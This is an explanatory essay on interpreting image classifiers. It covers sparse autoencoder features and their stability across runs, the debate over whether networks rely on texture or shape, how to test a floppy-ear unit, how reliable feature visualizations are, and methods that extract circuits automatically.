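Here b is a constant list, each d is the direction of a feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. The autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has units. It calculates each strength with a weighted sum and a ReLU:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

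where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features. A higher λ makes the description sparser.

In the two-unit example, the autoencoder could describe a car as a floppy ear at 2 plus an upright ear at 2, for a total strength of 4. If it has learned a separate car direction of (0.71, 0.71), it can describe the same responses with one feature at strength 2.83, so the penalty favours the car feature. However, the autoencoder would also use the car feature for an image containing both kinds of ear, because the two units would respond exactly as they do to a car.

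Researchers can also calculate the weights between features and later units. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines the weight between two directions as the sum of the weights between their units, each multiplied by the two units' shares in those directions. The car direction has a weight of 0.71 − 0.71 = 0 to the later floppy-ear unit and 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41 to the later car unit. These weights are much easier to interpret than those of units 1 and 2. However, the floppy-ear direction still has a weight of 1 to the car unit, and only the constant of −2 stops it from activating that unit.

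Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. She sampled responses from ten positions in each ImageNet image, favouring those with strong responses because most positions, such as those in backgrounds, produce weak ones. She also looked at photographs from ten levels of each feature's activation, since the strongest examples alone can be misleading.

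She then tested mixed3b's curve features on drawn curves, as the Circuits researchers had done with individual units. Some features closely matched known curve detectors, while the extra ones mentioned earlier responded most strongly to orientations where no single unit peaked.

Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder represented it mainly with three features: one for each curve and one for both. She suspected that the combined feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. As λ increased, the combined feature became weaker and the separate ones stronger. This supports her explanation that the unit stores two curves in superposition. It also shows that the list of features depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

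Gorton describes the work as a very early report and doesn't claim to have shown systematically that the features are better than units. In mixed3a and mixed3b, she trained on only one of the parallel branches, so she missed some features that spread over several branches. She also found better parts for a circuit but didn't trace the weights between them. Her main results stop three layers before the car unit.

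### Whether the same features come back

Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting numbers should find the same features if those features belong to the network. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this on several image networks in *Archetypal SAE*. They paired each feature from one run with a feature from another and averaged the cosines between their directions. On DINOv2, the average was 0.71 for a plain sparse autoencoder and 0.54 for a common version that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. In one case, the second most important feature for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run.

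Fel and colleagues suggest that a value of around 0.5 means roughly that half the features survive and the rest are new. The average alone can't show this, because it could be the same if every feature had partly changed. In either case, a trace built from one run's features may not be reproducible.

They addressed this by requiring each direction to be close to a weighted average of real responses. To make this practical, they used the centres of 32,000 clusters of responses. The average cosine between runs rose to 0.93, with almost no loss of accuracy.

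Brzozowski and Chung argue in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) that this agreement came from the runs' shared starting point. Both runs began with the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training. On DINOv2's responses to rabbit photographs, the distance between runs was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts and 0.243 for the archetypal version. Giving ordinary autoencoders the shared start reduced the distance to 0.068. On a language model, archetypal autoencoders with random starts moved towards each other about half as fast as ordinary ones.

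This is a strong objection to the claim about stability, because ordinary autoencoders with a shared starting point agreed more closely across runs than the proposed archetypal autoencoders did. But Brzozowski and Chung tested only one class of images and didn't try other settings, and they leave open whether archetypal autoencoders have other benefits.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects either. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a network's responses, then separately removed the closest match found in another run. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, the second of which learned from images with text. Both cut an image into patches and represent each patch with a list of numbers called a token. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes in the network's output was at most half the size of the first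 change.

| Network and layer | Average number of active features per token | Pairs that passed, out of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other runs, out of 640 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many features | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders with random directions, so the agreement wasn't due to chance. But in layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that looked like strong matches failed. Silencing a fur feature from one run could therefore have a different effect from silencing what seemed to be the same feature in another.

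The share of passing pairs was lowest when the most features were active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern in autoencoders trained on a billion tokens. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. With fewer features active, more training generally increased stability. Li trained on only 4,000 images per setting, so his percentages might rise with more data.

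### Replies and remaining doubts

One reply is that features that fail to reappear when an autoencoder is retrained matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. Many features were stable and reappeared in nearly every other run. A smaller group was unstable and reappeared in almost none, and relatively few features fell in between. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. The directions of the unstable features also lay in roughly the same region in every run, and the researchers conclude that different runs often divide that region in different ways.

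If that also holds for images, a combination of features from one run might reproduce a feature from another. Li tried weighted combinations of all the features in the second autoencoder, but the number of successes barely increased, rising from 304 to 345 in layer 6 of DINOv2. Gerasimov and colleagues studied a language model and compared directions, while Li also required the features to be active on the same tokens, so Li's result doesn't refute theirs. But it suggests that a shared region isn't enough to repeat an ablation.

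Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, instead blame the quick calculation of feature strengths, a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. They replaced it with a separate optimization for every input. On artificial data with 3,072 known features, an ordinary autoencoder recovered the feature directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but this fell to 0.37 with 12,288 features. The new method recovered nearly all the directions in both cases. It also made results more consistent between runs on real image and language networks.

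In the artificial data, methods that gave more consistent results between runs also tended to recover more of the true features, which gives researchers a reason to care about consistency. But Choi and colleagues made the data by adding up a small number of independently chosen directions, the same structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. A real network may not store features that way, and then two runs could produce the same wrong features.

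Fel and colleagues tried to test whether the learned features matched the right parts, using images whose contents they knew. They made collages of four objects, recorded a network's responses, and checked whether a single learned feature could indicate the presence of each object. On ResNet-50, the version with a fixed number of active features was right 82% of the time, and the archetypal version 96%. If each collage had four different objects from the set of 20, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the 82% is only slightly better. On photographs of rabbits, the archetypal version also separated ears, faces and paws more clearly. These tests don't compare runs, so the objection about stability doesn't apply directly, but the shared starting point could still have contributed to the improvement.

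Even strong supporters of the approach treat its assumptions as provisional. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used an archetypal autoencoder to describe DINOv2 with 32,000 features, on the working hypothesis that its responses are sums of a few nearly perpendicular directions. They question this hypothesis in the second part of the work and propose a different geometry. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, likewise argue that sparse features are not the only way to divide up a network's activity, and that researchers should treat the choice between units, features and larger groups as a hypothesis. Researchers could test that choice for the car in mixed4d by removing a proposed car feature and checking whether the network still recognises dogs.

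## Testing whether a detector responds to an ear or only to fur

Removing a feature shows whether the network uses it, but not what the feature responds to. If spaniels have longer, wavier fur on their ears than on the rest of their bodies, a unit that responds only to long, wavy fur would have floppy ears in most of its top-activating images. Removing that unit would also make the network worse at recognising spaniels. A unit that responds to the ear itself would give the same two results.

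Olah raised this doubt about an apparent dog-head detector, unit 409 in mixed4b. His evidence was the unit's optimized image. The other tests in his talk were on curve detectors and a different head unit.

The optimized image is good evidence that unit 409 isn't a pure fur detector, because the optimization would be unlikely to arrange eyes and a snout into a head unless that raised the response. It is weaker evidence that fur alone can't activate the unit. Strong fur alone can activate the invented ear unit from the Labrador section, yet an image optimized for that unit would contain both fur and an outline.

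### One object's shape with another's texture

Much of the doubt about object detectors came from experiments on whole networks. In the best known of these, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. When they filled a cat's outline with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

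The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 categories such as dog, bear, bottle and car. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur, and the texture for bottles was many bottles together. They used only photographs that all four networks classified correctly. They then made 1,280 combinations using style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the texture statistics of another. People and networks assigned each combination to a category.

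The results below count only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues didn't rely on that result, because the networks had never seen such pictures in training and might have failed for that reason alone. The combined images were meant to look more like photographs, although many were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

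The preference for texture depended on the training images. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its five best guesses included the correct label 82.6% of the time. The same architecture can therefore learn to use either cue, and an ear unit in one network might depend on fur much more than an ear unit in another.

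### Recognising objects from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how well a network could classify images without information about how an object's parts fit together. They replaced most of the 3×3 convolutions in ResNet-50 with 1×1 convolutions, which limited the receptive fields in its last layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The resulting BagNets calculate the evidence for every class in each small patch and then average it over the image, so moving the patches around would not change the average.

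A BagNet with 17-pixel patches reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, about the same as AlexNet. One with 33-pixel patches reached 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore recognise most ImageNet photographs without combining an ear and a snout into a head.

This doesn't show that ordinary networks work that way, so Brendel and Bethge compared them with BagNets. In one test, they scrambled images with a texture-synthesis method that keeps many of an image's local statistics. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognize. The method doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

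Another test measured whether distant parts of an image affect the score independently. If a network only adds up local evidence, the effect of hiding several parts together equals the sum of their separate effects:

s(image) − s(all parts hidden) = Σ [s(image) − s(part i hidden)]

Suppose a muzzle adds 3 to a network's score for "dog" and an ear adds 2. If the network simply adds these contributions, hiding both parts lowers the score by 5, the sum of their separate effects. If the network counts the ear only when it also finds a muzzle, hiding the muzzle alone lowers the score by 5 and hiding the ear alone lowers it by 2. These separate effects add up to 7, but hiding both parts lowers the score by only 5. In VGG-16, the sum of the separate effects closely matched the effect of hiding the patches together when they were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions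 between patches, so they behaved less like BagNets.

BagNets are weaker evidence that networks rely on texture than they first appear, because a small patch can contain a shape. Brendel and Bethge found that flamingos' beaks supplied much of the evidence for "flamingo", and that eyes and legs mattered for animals generally. A distant dog's ear, 20 pixels long, would fit in a 33-pixel patch, so a BagNet could detect it by its outline without using its position on the head.

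### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to several features of the experiments with combined images. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline from the original object. It also covered the background, which gave networks more places to find it. People chose their answers by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

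They instead took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time and measured how often people and networks still recognised the object. The 800 photographs came from 16 everyday categories of the same kind. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. The pieces of a 3 by 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, so shuffling them disrupts an object's overall shape but can leave a whole ear intact. The pieces of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them also disrupts local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but tends to preserve strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The 20 human participants chose from written category names instead of icons.

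Each figure below is the accuracy on the altered photographs divided by the accuracy on the originals:

| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer trained with CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

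Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. A ResNet-50 depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions included the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a breed with hanging ears, for which the network relied unusually heavily on texture.

The comparison depends on how strongly each cue was weakened. By the researchers' measures, a typical bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while a 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. These percentages aren't on a common scale. The shape measure compares edges at the same position before and after shuffling, so an eye that moves intact to another part of the picture counts as lost shape. A stronger filter might have narrowed the gap between texture and shape, but it would also have blurred more edges.

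Shuffling may also disrupt some textures. The researchers concluded that it left the texture intact, but they measured only local contrast and fine detail, which hardly change when pieces of fur move. For example, a cut through a parting in the fur could stop one of InceptionV1's oriented fur detectors from activating, and the researchers would count that as reliance on shape.

The cuts also add straight lines to the picture. To test the effect of these lines, the researchers drew the seams of a shuffled image over the original without moving the pieces. With a 4 by 4 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.81 with the seams alone and 0.55 with shuffling. With an 8 by 8 grid, it scored 0.54 and 0.07. The seams therefore account for part of the drop in score, but not most of it.

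Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, support much of the criticism of the combined images but think Burgert's approach doesn't fully account for low-level texture. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in sample images. Agreement on the textures in the original combined images was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape correctly in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%, on average. Only answers that match the shape or the texture are counted, so a network with exactly those figures would choose texture in 84% (21/25) of the counted answers, even though it recognised neither cue in three-quarters of the images.

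Kim and colleagues therefore made a new set of 6,000 images, with shapes from ten classes such as clocks and textures from ten others such as strawberries. They scored the network's sensitivity to each cue as one divided by the rank it gave the correct class, so second place scores 1/2. To measure texture preference, they divided the average score for texture by the sum of the averages for texture and shape. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 by this measure, compared with 0.77 on the original combined images.

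The value of 0.49 doesn't prove that ResNet-50 uses both cues equally. The shapes and textures come from different classes, which the researchers chose partly because people and networks could recognise them, so other classes could change the balance. Their separate scores for shape and texture are more useful because they can show that a network is good or bad at using both. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher scores on either cue tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

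### Preferring texture is different from relying on it

A network can choose texture over shape when the two conflict and still depend more on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose a cat's shape adds 2 to a network's score for "cat" and its fur adds 1.5. In an ordinary photograph where the strongest wrong answer scores 1.7, the network would still answer "cat" without the fur, but not without the shape. In an image that combines the cat's shape with elephant skin, the skin covers the background as well as the cat and adds 3 to the score for "elephant", so the network answers "elephant".

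| Image | Score for "cat" | Strongest other score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cat | 3.5 | 1.7 | Cat |
| Cat without its fur texture | 2 | 1.7 | Cat |
| Cat's fur without its shape | 1.5 | 1.7 | Wrong |
| Cat's shape with elephant skin everywhere | 2 | 3 | Elephant |

The last row looks like a preference for texture, but the two middle rows show that the network needs the shape, not the fur, to answer correctly. If the strongest wrong answer in an ordinary photograph scored only 1, the network would still be right with either cue removed, so it would depend on neither individually. It would still output "elephant" in the last row, however.

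The 2018 and 2025 results can both be correct, because the first measures which cue a network follows when the two disagree, and the second measures how much accuracy it loses when one cue is weaker. The second is more relevant to the path from fur to ears, because a dog's fur and outline normally agree. But it still measures the network's final answer, which depends on hundreds of units besides the ones for ears.

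### Why results for a whole network don't settle what one unit detects

InceptionV1 chose texture in 68.8% of the answers that counted, but some of its units, such as curve detectors, respond strongly to plain drawings, while others, such as unit 143 in mixed4a, respond mainly to fur. We therefore can't infer from a network's overall preference whether an ear detector responds to the shape of an ear or mainly to fur.

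A network's final label doesn't show what its ear units respond to, because the label combines the output of many units. If fur units add 10 to the score for "Labrador" and ear units add 2, replacing the fur with elephant skin could change the label even if the ear units respond only to outlines and still add 2. Later layers can also fail to use information that earlier units detect. Burgert and colleagues cite previous work that found shape information in the deeper layers of networks that didn't use it consistently to classify images.

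A network that relies on shape overall could still contain an "ear" unit that responds only to fur, because other units might detect the outlines. To find out what the unit detects, an experimenter has to change the ear and measure the unit's own response.

### A test for a floppy-ear unit

An experimenter could add adjustable ears and fur to the 3D dog head that the Circuits researchers suggested, place an ear where it excites the unit most, then change its fur and its outline separately, keeping its size, brightness and position the same. Five images are enough to separate four explanations of the unit:

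| Image | Detects fur | Detects hanging shapes | Needs fur inside a hanging shape | Adds up fur and curved edges anywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Furry hanging ear | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Smooth hanging ear | Weak | Strong | Weak | Medium |
| Fur that fills the image, with no outline | Strong | Weak | Weak | Medium |
| Furry pointed ear | Strong | Weak | Weak | Medium |
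| Furry hanging ear with its patches shuffled | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |

The shuffled ear is the only image that clearly separates the last two explanations when both cues are present. It contains fur and most of the curved edges, but they are not arranged as an ear. In *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020) give some reason to expect a texture detector to still respond to it. They trained networks on small images rearranged in a fixed way and found that this impaired texture recognition much less than object recognition. But they tested whole networks on different tasks, not single units.

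Shuffling pieces of an ear adds seams, so the experimenter should also test the unit on an intact ear with the seams drawn on it, as in Burgert's experiment. Shuffling also breaks up partings and other patterns in the hair. If shuffling a plain sheet of fur lowers the response as much as shuffling an ear, the broken hair patterns are probably responsible, and the result gives little evidence of whether the unit responds to the ear's shape. The pieces should also be large enough to preserve the fur. A 75-pixel ear cut into nine pieces of 25 pixels keeps recognisable stretches of hair, but pieces of 8 pixels might destroy the fur along with the ear.

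A weak response from the ear unit to the smooth ear is ambiguous. A hairless dog's ear is unlike almost anything in ImageNet, so it might not activate the earlier units that normally detect an ear's outline. The experimenter can check this by recording the curve and boundary units in mixed3b. If they respond as strongly to the smooth ear as to the furry one, the missing fur is the likely cause of the ear unit's weak response. If they don't respond, the smooth ear needs more realistic shading before the result can be interpreted.

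The fur should also vary in length, colour and contrast, because a unit that doesn't respond to faint fur alone may respond to more pronounced fur, which a single image would miss. Some images should show the ear without the rest of the dog, because a unit that responds to the ear only when the head is visible may be relying on the head. Others should show a hanging piece of cloth with the same outline as the ear, to test whether the unit responds to ears specifically or to any hanging shape.

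It would help to record the weighted sum before the ReLU as well as the final response. For the invented ear unit, the sum is 2 × fur + 3 × outline − 4, and the four combinations of fur and outline at strength 1 give:

| | Outline | No outline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fur | 1 | −2 |
| No fur | −1 | −4 |

The ReLU turns all the negative values into 0, so the unit seems to need both cues equally. The sums show that each cue moves the unit towards its threshold and that the outline moves it further. They also make it possible to calculate how much the cues depend on each other:

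interaction = both − fur only − outline only + neither

Here the interaction before the ReLU is 1 − (−2) − (−1) + (−4) = 0, so the two cues add. After the ReLU, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If a real ear unit had a large interaction before its ReLU, then earlier units must already respond to particular combinations of fur and outline, and the trace would have to continue to those units.

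Real results would probably fall between the columns of the first table. Suppose the furry hanging ear gives a response of 10, the smooth ear 7, the sheet of fur 1 and the pointed ear 2. The unit would mainly detect a hanging shape, with some help from fur. If the furry hanging ear still gave 10, but the smooth ear gave 1 and the sheet of fur and the pointed ear each gave 8, the unit would be a fur detector with a slight preference for floppy ears, much like unit 143. "Ears are built from fur" would be misleading in both cases, because the first unit hardly needs fur and the second responds to fur almost as strongly when there is no ear.

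Nobody seems to have published such a test of InceptionV1's floppy-ear units.

### How far to trust the labels

Until someone runs such a test, the label "floppy ear" rests mostly on optimized images and photographs. Geirhos and colleagues challenged the reliability of optimized images, also called feature visualizations, in *Don't trust your eyes*. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel write in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that this work showed feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable and can mislead.

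A hypothetical unit might have a weight of 1 from fur and 10 from a pattern of fine rings. No photograph in the dataset contains the rings, so the unit acts as a fur detector in practice, and the photographs that activate it most all show fur. Optimization isn't limited to photographs, so it would find the rings and produce an image with no fur. Researchers could tell that something was wrong because the optimized image wouldn't match the photographs. They would have no such clue if the optimized image showed a convincing ear but the unit also responded, somewhat less strongly, to plain fur.

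Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much such images help people. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. These examples were either photographs or optimized images. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more.

With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Guessing gives 50%, so 80% is what we would expect if people knew the answer in 60% of the trials and guessed in the rest. Optimized images helped less than photographs for every network. Newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and people scored lower on two of the newest, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. These results represent typical units better than the examples in the Circuits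 articles do, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose units at random, while floppy-ear units became well known partly because their images look so clear.

Participants could have scored 80% without being able to label 80% of the units correctly. In the main experiment, one photograph was among those that activated the unit most, and the other was among those that activated it least. If one showed a spaniel and the other a bridge, a participant who thought the unit detected fur would give the same correct answer as one who thought it detected floppy ears. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance fell dramatically when they made the task harder by choosing photographs that produced less extreme responses.

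A version of their task could test the ear label directly. Participants would see two photographs, one of a dog's furry flank and one of a short-haired hound's ear, and predict which activates the unit more. If the example images led most people to choose the ear but the unit responded more to the flank, the images would have misled them about what the unit detects.

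## Circuits extracted automatically from convolutional networks

Even with trustworthy labels, researchers have to find out which units connect to which. The Circuits researchers spent months on the curve family alone, so others have written programs that choose the units and connections automatically. A program can cover a whole network and applies the same rule everywhere, but that rule limits what the program can find. Some rules favour fur over outlines, or leave out inhibitory connections, whatever concept is being traced.

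None of the studies below traces how a network detects floppy ears, but their extraction rules are precise enough to work out how they would treat a fur or curve unit that helps detect one.

### Starting from example images

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, let the user define a concept by supplying example images. For each image, they score the link from a unit m to a unit n in the next layer as

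attribution(m → n) = |a(m)| × ∂‖a(n)‖/∂a(m)

Here a(m) is m's response, and ‖a(n)‖ is the overall strength of n's response, computed as the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. The score is again activation times gradient, with a unit in the next layer as the target. The researchers average the scores over all the example images. A unit that inhibits n gets a negative score, so an algorithm that selects the highest scores tends to leave it out.

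The user also chooses k, the number of units the circuit will have in each layer. The algorithm starts with the k units in the first layer that contribute most to the next layer as a whole. In each later layer, it picks the k units that receive most from the units it has just chosen. It then sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, reselecting each layer's units based on those currently chosen in the neighbouring layer, until the selection stops changing.

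An invented example with three units in each of two layers shows what the sweeps do:

| | Ear unit | Snout unit | Lawn unit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fur unit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Curve unit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grass unit | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With k = 1, the algorithm starts with the fur unit, which has the largest total, and adds the ear unit, which receives most from it. It then works backward and replaces fur with the curve unit, which contributes most to the ear unit. With k = 2, it starts with fur and grass but ends with curve and grass in the first layer, and ear and lawn in the second. Fur supplies 3 of the ear unit's 7 points of attribution, but it is left out because the lawns in the photographs led the algorithm to give one of the two first-layer places to grass. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the ear came from outlines alone. Rajaram and colleagues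 name the fixed number of units per layer as the method's main limitation.

### Recovering the car circuit

The researchers tested the algorithm on a known circuit. Olah and colleagues had traced the car detector in mixed4c, unit 447, to three units in mixed4b that detect wheels, windows and car bodies. With k = 5 and 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, the algorithm selected all four units. It also selected others in mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d, all of which responded to features of cars.

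This check is reasonable but not very hard to pass, because car detectors respond strongly to photographs of cars, and a plain list of the most active units might have included the same four. The result for mixed4d is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the network spreads the car feature over dog units in that layer. Both can be true if mixed4d also has some car units, but then an algorithm limited to five units would pick the obvious car detectors and miss the dog units that hold the rest of the feature.

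To test whether the circuit mattered, the researchers ran photographs of sports cars through the network and replaced the activity along the circuit's paths with activity from a photograph of a banana. This changed the output more than doing the same to circuits chosen by the size of the weights, by attribution to the class scores, or at random.

### A dataset with known ingredients

In an ordinary classifier, nobody knows in advance which concepts the network combines. Rajaram and colleagues therefore made a dataset called CatFish, in which each image shows two small pictures from different ImageNet classes on a plain background. The label is the pair, such as "tabby-pajama", and there are 20 pairs made from ten classes. The team then trained InceptionV1 further on 60,000 of these images.

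To find the circuit for a single concept such as "tabby", they used 25 images that each contained two tabbies. They then cut the links between the circuit's first two layers by setting the circuit's first-layer units to zero, recalculating the second layer, and restoring the original values of every second-layer unit outside the circuit. This removed only the signals passing from the circuit's first-layer units to its second-layer units.

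Cutting a concept's circuit reduced accuracy on pairs that included the concept much more than cutting the most active units did. Accuracy on other pairs rose slightly. After the researchers cut the sports-car circuit, the network could still recognize the loafer in an image of a sports car and a loafer, but not the car, and it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the classes that included a loafer.

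Selecting units by the size of their weights had almost no effect, like selecting them at random. This doesn't discredit reading weights by hand, because Olah and colleagues started from a unit they knew detected cars, whereas the size of a weight alone gives no information about any particular concept.

The circuit for a pair also overlapped strongly with the combined circuits for its two members. This supports the idea that networks reuse parts, but the parts in CatFish are unusually easy to separate. The network had learned to recognise tabbies and pajamas before it was shown CatFish, and the two occupy different places in the image, whereas fur and the outline of an ear share the same pixels. The experiment shows that the tabby circuit carries information about tabbies, but not how the network builds the concept of a tabby from textures and parts.

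The choice of k mattered little, except at very low values. The researchers compared circuits of neighbouring sizes by dividing the number of units they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. This ratio never fell below 0.85. For comparison, it would be 0.91 if a circuit with 50 units per layer were entirely contained in one with 55.

They also used the method to fix a weakness in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. When a photograph of a traffic light had the name of the opposite colour written over it, CLIP identified the light correctly only 3% of the time. The researchers used 50 example images to find a circuit for text, then removed it. In the best of several settings, removing 6% of the connections in one layer raised accuracy to 87%.

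A circuit extracted for floppy ears would depend heavily on the example images. Photographs of whole spaniels would give a circuit for spaniels, and perhaps for background such as lawns. Cropping the photographs to the ears would help, but the algorithm would still choose its own units in the last layer. A more direct version would fix the floppy-ear unit as the circuit's only unit in that layer and let the algorithm choose only the units in earlier layers.

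### Concepts as directions

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, describe each layer by a set of directions, which they call concepts, rather than by individual units, so a feature can be spread over many units.

The researchers begin with 50 photographs of one class and divide each photograph into regions where a late layer responds similarly. They divide each region further using the responses of the previous layer, and repeat this layer by layer towards the input. For each region, they black out the rest of the photograph, run the result through the network and average the layer's response over all positions. They use k-means to sort these averages into 25 clusters per layer, then discard the small clusters. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.

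To link an earlier concept to a later one, they train a linear classifier to tell regions that show the earlier concept from random images. The direction v, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the earlier concept. For each region x that belongs to the later concept, they calculate whether a small step along v brings the later layer's response f(x) closer to that concept's centre q:

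S(x) = −∇‖f(x) − q‖ · v

The gradient is taken with respect to the earlier layer's response. Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but it is needed to make S positive when the distance shrinks, as they intend. The link's weight is the share of regions for which S is positive.

The weight therefore measures how consistently one concept promotes another, regardless of how strongly. For example, a step towards fur might move the response closer to the ear concept by 0.01 in nine out of ten regions, while a step towards an outline moves it closer by 5 in six out of ten. Fur would then get a weight of 0.9 and the outline a weight of 0.6.

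A weight of 0.5 means that the earlier concept has no consistent effect on the later one, and the researchers drop links whose weights aren't statistically distinguishable from 0.5. They keep a link with a weight of 0.1, which means that the earlier concept nearly always pushes the response away from the later one. In the diagrams, darker lines mean larger weights, so this consistent inhibition looks like a faint contribution. This probably happens often in early layers. In a ResNet-50, the average weight in the earliest of four layers was 0.41.

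### A jay and a tow truck

One published graph shows how GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) recognises a jay across three layers. The last layer, mixed5b, has separate concepts for blue jays and other jays. These draw on mixed4c concepts for bird parts, tree branches and background. The background concepts in mixed5b draw only on branches and leaves. Branches therefore help the network detect both the bird and its surroundings, which a trace limited to bird parts would miss.

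The concepts in mixed4c draw in turn on colours and "bird parts" in conv3, a layer equivalent to conv2d2. Each position in that layer depends on a patch only 19 pixels across, too small for most parts of a bird. The label probably comes from how the researchers cut out the regions, which follow boundaries found in later layers. The concept itself may be only the average colour and texture inside those regions.

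In a graph of all the convolutional layers of VGG-16 for "tow truck", concepts for wheels and asphalt in the middle of the network contribute to a concept for a wheel on a road. This combines an object with a texture, much as an ear concept might combine an outline with fur. However, averaging over positions removes the arrangement of the parts, so the graph couldn't show whether the fur has to be inside the outline. Blacking out the surroundings also gives every region a sharp edge, so even a patch of fur from a dog's flank would have an outline.

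To check that the concepts mattered, the researchers weakened one concept in each of four layers. Accuracy on the class fell faster than when they weakened random directions. Concepts with stronger paths to the output also tended to produce higher class scores when presented to the network alone. These results support the concepts and the graph as a whole, but don't test single links such as the one from asphalt to the wheel.

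### How many earlier concepts feed each one

Kowal and colleagues also counted the connections between concepts, using graphs of every layer for ten classes in two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and MobileNetV3, and a transformer. Each concept drew on 5 to 15 concepts in the previous layer, but only about two near the output. The number of concepts per layer peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network and fell to about two in the final layer, typically one for the object and one for the background.

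If a concept draws on 15 of the 20 concepts before it, the graph is densely connected, unlike a tree in which fur leads to an ear and the ear leads to a dog. These counts depend partly on the method, which allows at most 25 clusters and includes weak links.

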